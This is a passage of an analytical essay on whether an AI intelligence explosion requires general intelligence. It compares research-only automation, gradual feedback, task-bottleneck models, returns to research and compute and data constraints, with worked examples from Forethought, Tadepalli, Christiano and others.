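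AI companies have also not built up their research tools in quite this way. They use language models with very broad training for code, data and experiments alike, so a system that knows only about AI research is unlikely. But a system can have broad knowledge and still have narrow skills. Drexler gives the example of a translation system, which might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry and still do nothing except translate. Similarly, an automated AI researcher could have absorbed many law books from its training text and still be unable to handle a legal case from start to finish. The research-only view requires a system with this kind of uneven skill, however broad its knowledge is.

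### What the software loop demands

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes the system more exactly. It defines ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation) as AI that could replace any remote research worker at the companies advancing the state of the art. ASARA would form research questions, design and run experiments, and build and test the resulting systems. The definition doesn't require it to do any work outside AI research.

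ASARA may be expensive to run at first, so it may not count as full automation under a definition that includes cost. The first systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. If so, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to reduce the computation needed soon afterwards.

In their toy model, AI workers only write papers on making AI more efficient, and whether they could do anything else makes no difference to the pace of progress. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many workers. The doublings speed up if each takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, and slow down if each takes three times as many.

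Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AI could automate AI research before robotics and other fields, because AI researchers work on computers. The resulting systems could then help with robotics. He offered this as an answer to the common doubt that AI will change the world quickly when robots are still clumsy and many jobs are hard to automate.

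Other parts of AI development could also form feedback loops, and they demand much more. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares loops in software, in the technology of AI chips and in the production of those chips:

| Feedback loop | Work that AI must take over | Main delay in each round | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research and engineering at AI companies | Months, to train a new model | About 50% |
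| Chip technology | All research at chip designers, chip makers and their equipment suppliers | Many months, to adapt factories and print new chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | All labour for building and running chip factories, including mining and transport | Years, to build new factories | About 80% |

Automating AI software research requires the fewest skills. Forethought expects it to come first partly because the work is entirely virtual, and partly because AI companies can generate the necessary training data themselves and have direct access to their own workflows. Semiconductor research is more varied, and much of the expertise passes from master to apprentice in companies that do not build AI. Its experiments also take place in the physical world, so automatic feedback is harder to get. Automating chip production also requires advanced robots.

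The last column of the table shows that the software loop, which needs the fewest skills, is also the least likely to keep accelerating by itself. The estimated chance rises to about 75% with chip technology added and to about 90% with all three loops running. Forethought stresses that these numbers are very rough, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. Still, if the software loop turns out to be too weak, an explosion may have to wait for AI systems that can do semiconductor research or run a factory. Broader skills would then be necessary in practice, even though the software loop doesn't require them in principle. They would have to cover the chip industry but not teaching or diplomacy.

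Research-only systems could also start an intelligence explosion that systems with wider skills then continue. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion slows down after a gain of about a thousandfold, and explosions that also involve improvements in chips come later.

### The condition for acceleration

The distinction between narrow and broad capabilities allows a precise version of the claim. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency, A, is higher when AI developers need less computing power to train a system to a given level. Better algorithms raise both narrow capability, C₁, and broad capability, C₂, but only C₁ feeds back into research. With computing power held fixed, progress in algorithms keeps speeding up by itself if

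ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) > 1

Ȧ is the rate at which new improvements arrive. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity in the brackets changes when the second rises by 1%.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. This changes the rate at which further improvements arrive in two ways. First, earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or harder to find, and the first term measures the net effect. Second, better algorithms make AI systems more capable at research, and more capable systems find improvements faster. The second term is the product of these last two effects. If both terms together raise the arrival rate by more than 1%, that rate is growing faster than efficiency itself, so the growth rate of efficiency rises.

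In an invented example, the direct route contributes 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency raises narrow capability by 2%, and each 1% gain in narrow capability speeds up research by 0.3%. The second term is then 0.6 and the total is 1.1, so every doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 7%. If each 1% gain in narrow capability speeds up research by only 0.2%, the total is 0.9 and every doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7%.

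The familiar condition that r must be above 1 is a special case. With full automation and a fixed stock of chips, narrow capability is the supply of research labour, which rises in proportion to efficiency. The direct route contributes 1 − β and the other route contributes λ, so their sum is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

The condition does not include broad capability, so meeting it would accelerate algorithmic progress even if the AI system were hopeless at everything in C₂. (Whether broad capabilities also improve faster depends on how much of the efficiency gain carries over to them.) This result is the clearest statement of the research-only view, but it follows directly from the model's assumption that C₂ has no influence on research. Cunningham and colleagues call this clean division of abilities a strong simplification. They think a real narrow acceleration would probably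 cover many tasks with easily checked answers, including much of mathematics and programming.

Someone who thinks good research requires broad judgement could add a third term, ε(Ȧ, C₂) × ε(C₂, A), for the contribution of broad capability. In the example where the total was 0.9, progress would then accelerate only if this term added more than 0.1. Whether broad capability is necessary then depends on whether the narrow terms can add up to more than 1 without it. Nobody has measured the terms separately, so the model shows that the research-only view is coherent but not that it is true.

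A related model in the same paper shows why being good at some parts of AI research may not be enough. Suppose that running an AI system involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, the total would fall by only half. Progress would speed up briefly, then stall until AI could improve the other process too. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If a piece of software already uses a chip at 50% of its potential, better software can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with new architectures, where checking takes many. A system that starts a lasting explosion would therefore have to cover all the essential parts of AI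 research, not just code optimisation.

They still think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term for narrow capabilities than for broad ones. They think AI research agents could make progress on benchmarks while remaining worse at making major breakthroughs, such as methods that let a model learn efficiently in a new environment. But an agent trying only to raise benchmark scores might stumble on such a method, and narrow progress could then quickly become broad.

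### The order forecasters expect

Forecasters who accept this view expect AI research to be automated before AI reaches general ability. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a sequence of milestones in which AI takes over coding at a leading company, then research, and only later surpasses people in every intellectual field. Forethought's sequence is similar, with software coming before chips and factories.

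Published dates are harder to compare, because different people have forecast different events. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. Anthropic is one of the companies trying to build such a system. In 2025, Erdil published a median forecast of about 20 years for AI that can do all remote work, which would be the mid-2040s. The gap of more than 15 years between the two forecasts mostly reflects a disagreement about how fast AI is advancing, and Erdil does not expect such a gap between automated AI research and automated remote work. Evidence about which will come first has to come from people who forecast dates for both.

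An AI system that could build its successor would also not guarantee an explosion. In a survey that the evaluation organisation METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting competitions, gave 8%. The survey predates Clark's forecast by nine months, a long time in this field, but it covers the pace of progress, not only what AI systems can do.

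### Whether an AI researcher is already a general intelligence

Critics can reply that a system able to do all of AI research is already a general intelligence. If so, an explosion started by such a system would confirm that general intelligence has to come first.

Some of the view's own supporters describe automated AI research as general intelligence. Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, which a complete set of AI research services would provide. "Automated service development is general intelligence", he wrote in his conference slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). In a talk at EA Global (2018), an effective altruism conference, he explained that he avoids the term AGI because people take it to mean an agent. He argues against the need for a single general agent, but accepts general intelligence in his own sense as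 part of the process. Eth and Davidson likewise call the workers in their toy model "AGIs", although these workers only need to do software research.

The critics are right on Drexler's definition, but only because it defines general intelligence as the ability to build new AI capabilities. If general intelligence means the ability to do roughly the full range of intellectual work, their reply fails, because building a system that can do something is different from being able to do it. Researchers at DeepMind built a program that beat the world's best Go players, which none of the researchers could have done themselves. Chalmers makes the same distinction in his formal argument, which doesn't require the ability to design systems to go along with some other ability H, only with the ability to create systems that have H. In his example, H is happiness, and better designers may be no happier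 than worse ones but may well be better at creating happy systems.

The breadth argument, that a complete AI researcher's skills would carry over to most computer work, supports a version of the reply that does not depend on definitions. Suppose a fully automated AI researcher is given the job of an office manager. If it reads the manuals, watches a few weeks of work and then does the job well with no further training, it was already general in the learning sense. Suppose instead that it fails, but copies of it collect data on office work, design a training programme and produce a successor that can do the job three months later. In that case, a research-only system started the explosion, and general intelligence was an early product of it.

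Calling the system in the second case "general" would not change what happened, and much of the dispute over full automation is similarly about labels. Both sides can agree that a system able to do all of AI research would have general ability or could soon produce it. They disagree about what to call the system and about a delay that might last only months. But the delay could be much longer, because the successor in the second case depends on good data about office work and a way to tell whether the work was done well. If those are scarce, AI research could speed up for a long time without producing a competent manager.

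However the terms are defined, there is still a factual disagreement about whether training on AI experiments alone can produce research judgement. The answer would matter less if acceleration began before full automation, while people still supplied some of the judgement. The AI systems would then lack part of the skill of even one occupation, so it would be very hard to call them generally intelligent.

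## The view that the feedback strengthens by degrees, with no threshold of generality

AI systems can speed up AI research without replacing the researchers, by taking over a growing share of their work. On the gradual view, every increase in that share makes the feedback loop a little stronger. An intelligence explosion, if one happens, would be the late, rapid stage of a process that began years earlier with tools of modest ability. General intelligence may appear during that process, but its arrival would not begin a new phase.

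### Mediocre before excellent

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for this view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. The essay revisited some of the economist Robin Hanson's older arguments and added new ones, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the debate. On self-improvement, Christiano argues that a system mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is excellent at it. Because the mediocre system will already be helping with research, he expects progress to be faster than usual by the time the excellent one arrives.

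The gradual view depends on mediocre systems being around long enough to matter, and Christiano argued that investors' incentives make this likely. Suppose a company can raise some sum of money to train a system capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, he reasoned, somebody could have raised half as much to train a system that would transform the world without being able to take it over, and collected six months of enormous profits. Investors seeking those profits would fill the gap between weak systems and strong ones. He therefore predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

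Christiano applied similar reasoning to generality itself. Developers choose what to build, and if a universal ability to learn is very valuable, they will accept high costs or low speed to get it early. It should therefore first appear in a weak form. This conflicts with the intuitive picture of early AI as a handicapped person whose handicap shrinks until, one day, the system can learn anything. Christiano even suspected that developers could already build universal learners, but didn't because the systems would be very slow and universality would do little for performance.

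In his published exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky called it "very plausibly true" that the first universal systems would be weaker than people, but he denied that this would give the world years of warning. The mediocre system might come only five days before the excellent one. Besides his examples from aviation and protein folding, he pointed to the arithmetic of nuclear chain reactions. With a multiplication factor of 0.999, one neutron leads to about 1,000 in total before the reaction dies out, whereas with a factor of 1.001 the total has no limit.

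The same arithmetic shows why a feedback loop can matter before it sustains itself. If every improvement in AI leads directly to further improvements half as large, the eventual total is twice the original improvement. With a factor of 0.9 it is ten times, and with 0.99 a hundred times. As with the nuclear pile, the factor can pass 1 without any new kind of ability.

How abrupt the change looks therefore depends on how quickly the factor rises. If it climbs from 0.5 to 0.99 over several years, AI developers see progress speed up throughout. If a single discovery takes it from 0.5 to 1.1, they see very little speedup beforehand. Yudkowsky's precedent for a quick rise is that people went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, an instant by the standards of evolution. But that compares human culture with natural selection,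 a far slower process. In an AI company, researchers are already improving the technology at human speed when AI begins to help, so the comparison gives little reason to expect a jump within a month.

Gradual acceleration can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post about an earlier model by Tom Davidson, describes three stages. Early systems, such as the code-writing model Codex, speed up AI research slightly. Intermediate systems might do more, for example by predicting good settings for a training run. Later systems, which are close to human ability and can work alone, do most of the research. The early stages take slightly less time than a forecaster would expect from human effort alone, and the last stages take much less.

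Christiano's forecast about world output is a poor test of this process. Yudkowsky expected ordinary economic growth almost to the end, because regulation and slow adoption hold back the use of new technology. If he is right, AI could strengthen the feedback inside AI companies for a long time without world output ever doubling over four years, and the change could still be sudden for everyone else.

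### What the remaining human tasks allow

The growth equation leaves out the limit that the remaining human tasks impose on research. It treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than he does.

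Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, using a model that the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed for automation in the whole economy. AI can do a share α of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. Research needs some of every task, so the ones AI cannot do become bottlenecks. Economists call this the Baumol effect. When some tasks become very cheap, the rest take up a growing share of the total cost, until they determine the overall pace. Aghion, Jones and Jones therefore emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

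The damage depends on σ, the ease of substituting one task for another. At σ = 0, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so extra work on one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Between 0 and 1, extra work can partly make up for the shortage. For example, a team that can write code with very little effort might try fifty versions of a method because it has no time to think hard about which one is best.

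If AI labour is unlimited, research capacity rises to

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human researchers could do alone. Two effects multiply to produce this ceiling. First, people stop doing the automated tasks and concentrate on the others, which puts 1/(1−α) times as much human work into each remaining task. Second, abundant work on the automated tasks partly substitutes for the scarce human work, which contributes a further factor of (1−α)^(−σ/(1−σ)). With 90% of tasks automated and σ = 0.61, the first effect is worth a factor of 10 and the second a factor of about 37, so the ceiling is about 370.

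AI labour is limited in practice. The next table applies the model to a laboratory whose computers supply ten or a thousand times as much research labour as its human staff. Each entry is the laboratory's research capacity as a multiple of the staff's own capacity.

| Share of tasks automated | AI labour 10 times human, σ = 0.61 | AI labour 1,000 times human, σ = 0.61 | Unlimited AI labour, σ = 0.61 | Unlimited AI labour, σ = 0 |
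|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 370 | 10 |
| 99% | 11 | 960 | 134,000 | 100 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour adds little, because human labour is already the limit. When AI labour is only ten times human labour, automating more than 90% of tasks adds nothing, because the same computers have to cover more work. Research capacity becomes very large only when AI can do most tasks and there is a lot of AI labour.

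The model also shows why feedback might strengthen as automation advances. At σ = 0.61, raising automation from 50% to 60% lifts the ceiling from 5.9 to about 10, while raising it from 80% to 90% lifts the ceiling from 62 to about 370. The later increase has a larger effect because it removes half of the remaining human work instead of a fifth.

Duplicated effort makes the pace of progress rise less than research capacity does. With 90% of tasks automated and a thousand times as much AI labour as human labour, roughly the ratio that Chan and colleagues' estimate implies, research capacity is 207. If λ = 0.4, progress is then about eight times faster, so ten years of advances would take around fifteen months, even though people would still do a tenth of the tasks. If tasks could not substitute for one another, progress would be only two and a half times faster.

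Nobody has measured σ for AI research. Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 from Epoch AI's model of AI automation, and similar models use 0.5 or 0.67. These values draw on evidence about capital and labour in the whole economy, which may be a poor guide to a laboratory. The higher σ is, the more powerful partial automation looks, and the weaker the case for expecting little until AI can do everything.

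Suppose 5% of the tasks in AI research require general intelligence and AI can do all the others. In the model, the ceiling is then 20 times human capacity if tasks cannot substitute for one another, and about 2,200 times if σ = 0.61. In either case, progress could not accelerate forever without general intelligence. But there could be a large jump first, and in the second case it might be large enough to compress years of progress into months.

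### The share of research that must be automated

A ceiling limits how far partial automation can go, but does not determine when growth becomes self-reinforcing. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) study that question in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Their model includes several kinds of research that help one another. For instance, better chips supply more AI labour, which can work on software, chips or the technology used in the rest of the economy.

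Growth in such a network becomes explosive if an improvement, after spreading through all the sectors it affects, returns as a larger one. A simplified version of this condition reproduces their main results. Let f be the share of a field's research that AI does, and r the field's own returns to research effort. Growth accelerates if the sum of f × r across all fields exceeds 1.

Hardware research alone illustrates the condition. Suppose AI does 20% of it and the supply of AI labour doubles. Total research input then rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15%. If r is 5, that increase is enough to double chip performance, which doubles the supply of AI labour again. The loop therefore exactly sustains itself at a 20% share, and each round is larger than the last at any higher share.

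The returns in the table are the ones that the published thresholds imply.

| Research that AI helps with | Combined returns | Share AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 5 | 1/5, or 20% |
| Software and hardware | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1/6, or about 17% |
| Everything, including the wider economy | about 7.5 | about 13% |
| Software only | 1 | 100%, and even then growth is only at the edge |

These percentages are low. An AI system that does 17% of the work in two technical fields is far from general intelligence. But the last row is much less favourable to an explosion, because software research, the field that AI companies can automate soonest, can barely sustain growth in this calibration even with no people involved.

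Crossing one of these thresholds would not feel abrupt, because the feedback is already strong just below it. Suppose the number of human hardware researchers grows at a steady rate. With AI doing 10% of hardware research, the long-run growth rate of chip performance is 1.8 times what it would be without AI. At 15% it is 3.4 times, and at 19% about 16 times. The multiplier is (1−f)/(1−5f), where f is the share of research done by AI, and it rises without limit as f approaches 20%. Growth depends on a growing human workforce until AI's share passes 20%, after which it can accelerate even with a fixed workforce.

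These shares are not comparable to the statement that AI systems write most of the code in AI companies, because writing code is only one part of software research. An AI system that writes 80% of the code may contribute a much smaller share of what the research needs. The thresholds also refer to explosive economic growth, not the compression of AI progress, although the same feedback can contribute to both.

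The thresholds also don't show when an intelligence explosion would happen. Suppose AI does 22% of hardware research, slightly above the threshold, and chip performance doubles every two years. If r is 5 and no work is duplicated, each doubling takes about 1.4% less time than the one before. Progress would then take fifty doublings, or more than seventy years, to become twice as fast. This is explosive growth in the mathematical sense, because it would eventually accelerate without limit, but it would not be an intelligence explosion in any useful sense.

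The largest reservation about these percentages is that they leave out bottlenecks. They depend on more AI labour always adding something to research, so that a fixed share of automation can support unlimited growth. This stops being true if tasks are harder to substitute for one another. With AI doing 20% of the tasks and σ = 0.61, unlimited AI labour would raise research capacity by less than 80%, and then the loop would stall. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek find that once they include bottlenecks, automation has to keep advancing for growth to remain explosive, so stopping at 13% or 20% would not be enough.

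Given that result, forecasters should pay less attention to the share of research that AI does today than to how fast the human share is shrinking. A laboratory that has automated 40% of its research and halves the remaining human work every year could be closer to an explosion than one stuck at 80%.

### An explosion in which people never drop out

Tadepalli's condition for an explosion includes the speed of automation. As AI technology improves, AI becomes more capable, meaning it can do a larger share of the tasks, and more efficient, meaning the same chips supply more labour on the tasks it can already do. The stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

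In the model, a 1% improvement in the level of technology shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ% and raises the AI labour from each chip by η%. From the formula for the ceiling, a shrinkage of μ% raises the most that research could achieve by μ/(1−σ)%. An explosion requires both of these to be greater than 1:

- efficiency returns, λη/β
- capability returns, λμ/((1−σ)β)

As before, λ captures duplicated effort and β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles for the same increase in effort.

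Gains in efficiency and gains in capability cannot replace each other in the long run. If efficiency rises quickly and capability slowly, laboratories will have enormous amounts of AI labour but will have to wait for people to finish the bottleneck tasks. If AI learns new tasks but becomes no more efficient, the fixed stock of chips has to be spread across more and more work. Research capacity then cannot exceed the sum of human and AI labour, which is why the table of research capacities stops at 11 when AI labour is ten times human labour. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers. Without that growth, the researchers cannot keep up as ideas get harder to find.

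In this model, the human share of research can shrink from 10% to 1% to 0.1%, but it never reaches zero. An explosion is still possible if that share shrinks fast enough. The model therefore has no level of automation at which the explosion begins, and no point at which AI must become general.

#### Estimating the two returns

To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli combines four measurements of how quickly the computing power AI needs to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen. The most heavily weighted measurement uses a test of graduate-level science questions. The cost for openly available models to reach a given score on it fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, after adjusting for better hardware. The combined estimate is that efficiency grew about 2.5 times a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4 times a year over a partly overlapping period. Efficiency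 therefore doubled 1.07 times for each doubling of research labour, barely above the required 1. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, which includes values well below 1.

Capability is harder to measure, since nobody has a full public list of the tasks in AI research and which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses time horizons instead. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate proceeds in four steps:

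1. On METR's tests, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about 2.8 times a year.
2. Better software accounts for about 46% of this growth and larger training runs for the rest. With chips fixed, the horizon would therefore double about 1.3 times a year.
3. The lengths of METR's own test tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. At σ = 0.61, this raises the ceiling on research capacity about tenfold.
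4. The ceiling therefore doubles about 4.3 times a year, while research labour doubles about 1.24 times. The capability returns are 3.45.

The figure seems comfortably above 1, but its 95% interval is 0.60 to 8.22, and the third step rests on little data. That step assumes that length is a good measure of difficulty, so that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. The estimate of how work divides between short and long tasks comes from 96 tasks, only 15 of which took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR's tasks are also scored automatically and have a clearly defined scope, whereas a researcher often has to decide what the task is.

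Someone who thinks AI research requires general intelligence would object to the assumption that every doubling removes 60% of what remains. If some tasks depend on an ability that longer time horizons do not bring, the human share will stop shrinking once only those tasks are left. The data do not rule this out, because the test tasks represent the hardest parts of research least. The model shows how an explosion could happen without general intelligence, but it assumes that automation meets no such barrier.

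#### What the simulations show

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. The results were:

| Conditions met | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% is a share of simulations, not the probability that an explosion will happen, and it depends on the ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. The comparison between the two conditions is more robust. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, so on this evidence a shortage of AI labour is a more likely obstacle than a shortage of skills. That counts against treating generality as the decisive condition, though there may be tasks that AI never learns.

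Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The four measurements behind the estimate differ by more than a factor of ten, from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. The lowest counts only improvements that help equally at any scale of training, so it excludes most of the historical gains, which depended on scale.

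The model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the computing power needed to train new models and run experiments, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be, because either need could slow or stop the feedback loop. The model also treats AI that surpasses the best people at a task as merely a more efficient worker on that task. An AI system with much better judgement than any person about which research directions to pursue might do more than that. Because the model represents AI only as a substitute for human labour, it misses this possibility and makes an explosion look harder than it may be.

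The simulations are also of limited use for understanding the near future. Tadepalli's condition describes the direction of growth in the long run, after technology has improved a great deal, and doesn't determine whether progress is speeding up this year. Early on, AI labour may be plentiful while AI can do few tasks, or AI may be able to do many tasks but have too few chips to run on. Even if one of the two conditions fails, progress could accelerate for a time before slowing down.

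If the human share of AI research keeps shrinking, AI systems will eventually do almost all of it. The breadth argument implies that they would then be close to general intelligence, but the explosion could have begun while people still did much of the work.

### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues describe temporary growth spurts that end when a part of the process that AI cannot improve limits the pace. These spurts may come one after another.

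A research project might take ten weeks, with four spent writing code, three preparing data, and three deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI gradually learns to write the code almost instantly, projects get faster every month while it learns, and some of the time saved goes into making the AI better at code. Once coding takes no time, the project still takes six weeks. That is 1.7 times as fast as before, and better coding can't make it any faster.

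If AI then takes over the data work, the project falls to three weeks, which doubles its speed. If AI later cuts the last part from three weeks to one, that triples the project's speed. Each speedup is larger than the last because less human work remains to slow the project. From the outside, progress at such a laboratory would look like a series of accelerations separated by plateaus.

Whether the spurts merge depends on what removing the next bottleneck requires. Suppose that automating data preparation and automating judgement would each have taken five years of research at the original pace. After the first spurt, automating data preparation takes three years, and after the second, automating judgement takes one and a half. The plateaus get shorter, and with enough bottlenecks of this kind, the series begins to look like continuous acceleration. But faster research doesn't shorten the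 wait if the next step requires a long experiment on scarce chips, or feedback from a product that customers will use for two years.

General judgement could belong to either group. If AI systems can acquire it through research like any other skill, successive partial improvements would bring it sooner, and the explosion would already be under way when it arrived. If it takes an idea that neither AI nor faster experiments help to find, the spurts would end and progress would return to the speed at which people have such ideas. During a spurt, the two cases look the same to people in the laboratory, because in both, projects finish sooner every month and AI does more of the work. Researchers could tell them apart by checking whether AI has started to do tasks it could not do before the spurt, or is only doing the same tasks faster.

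## Whether general intelligence would be enough

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity. If a system could do the full range of human intellectual work, including all of AI research, at no greater cost than people, there would be none of the bottleneck tasks that hold back partial automation. An explosion could still not happen if new ideas became too hard to find, if experiments needed more chips or data than anyone had, or if each round of improvement took too long. A more general system might cope with these problems better than people do, but generality alone would not eliminate them.

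### Diminishing returns

With full automation and a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Nobody can observe r under full automation yet, so researchers estimate it from the period when people did the research. They compare how quickly AI developers have reduced the computing power needed for a fixed result, such as recognising images with a given accuracy, with how quickly research effort has grown. They usually measure effort by counting the people publishing in the field. If efficiency doubles every 9 months while cumulative effort doubles every 12.5 months, r is about 1.4.

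That is also Epoch AI's median estimate for image recognition, where efficiency did double about every nine months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists it with Epoch AI's estimates for four other fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best use of limited resources) | 1.1 |
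| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from less data) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

Only chess has an estimate of r below 1, but the range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, and Forethought considers the other four fields less relevant to frontier AI. The table therefore supports the claim that r differs between fields more strongly than the claim that r is above 1 for frontier AI research.

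*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives more recent estimates for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the paper's central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last is entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues also work out what would happen if r stayed at these levels. Averaged across the three subfields, the exponent for duplicated effort (λ) is 1.40 and the exponent for ideas getting harder to find (β) is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from today's doubling time of roughly 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation starts from the present pace, so it leaves out the sudden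 jump in research labour that full automation would bring.

The λ of 1.40 in this projection is surprisingly high. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, so the projection of "within about 1.5 years" depends on more than r. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, the pace takes about 23 months to rise tenfold. If λ is 0.5, it takes about 44 months, which is still fast.

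The estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period they cover, and some software advances help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might find fewer advances of that kind, so the historical estimates may be too high. On the other hand, most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, which may make them too low. Counting researchers is also difficult. In the image recognition example, r would be about 0.9 if cumulative research effort had actually doubled every 8 months.

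The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) are more sceptical. They estimated a model of AI improving itself and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Their conclusion is closer to the other estimates than it seems, because a β of 1.01 already means that every doubling of software quality halves the growth rate if the number of researchers stays the same. An explosion could still happen even if ideas get much harder to find, as long as the supply of AI researchers grows quickly enough to compensate.

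### Chips and data

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a general intelligence would too. How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it cannot. If labour and computing power are complements, millions of automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips will soon be waiting for experiments to finish.

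Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether labour can substitute for computing power in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. With a standard production model that counts all the computing power available for research, they found that the two are substitutes, but they found that the two are complements when they adjusted the model for the growing size of leading AI models, on the assumption that useful experiments have to grow with them.

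The same history can support both answers. In an invented example, chips become four times cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies respond by using ten times as much computing power per researcher. Such a strong response to price suggests that companies can easily replace labour with chips. But if a useful experiment now needs ten times as much computing power, each researcher is running the same number of experiments as before, even though the price of an experiment has risen two and a half times relative to wages. That suggests companies cannot do without experiments.

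If labour and experiments each make up half the cost of research, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, unlimited labour would only double research capacity. Extra labour would add nothing if the elasticity were zero, but could raise research capacity without limit if it were above 1.

More efficient algorithms do not necessarily solve the problem. If an algorithm halves the computing power needed for a given experiment, a company can run twice as many experiments of that size. But it can also train a model effectively twice as large with the same chips, and testing ideas at the new scale takes as many chips as before. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments must keep growing in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they must. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from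 very small experiments. A system that was much better at such predictions would in effect replace chips with intelligence, though it would still have to run large-scale tests of ideas whose benefits appear only at that scale.

The answer probably differs between kinds of research. General systems could bring rapid gains where results can be checked with little computing power, but could still be limited by scarce chips in other areas, such as new architectures. Better historical data would help settle the question, but an experiment would be more informative. A company could, for instance, give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare how much they achieve.

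Data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. One way around the shortage is to train on problems whose answers a computer can check. This suits AI research fairly well, because an AI agent can change a program and measure the result. In biology, results may take months, so a general system could speed up AI research long before it learned much new biology.

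### The time each round takes

The growth equation assumes that a system benefits immediately from every tiny improvement, but a better training method does not help AI do research until somebody has trained a model with it. The length of each round of improvement, which Ord calls the generation time, limits what kind of explosion is possible.

For example, a measure of capability might start at 1 and grow at a rate equal to its square, with time measured in units of three months. If improvement is continuous, capability reaches infinity after three months. If the gain arrives only at the end of each three-month round, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after fifteen months. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite on every date.

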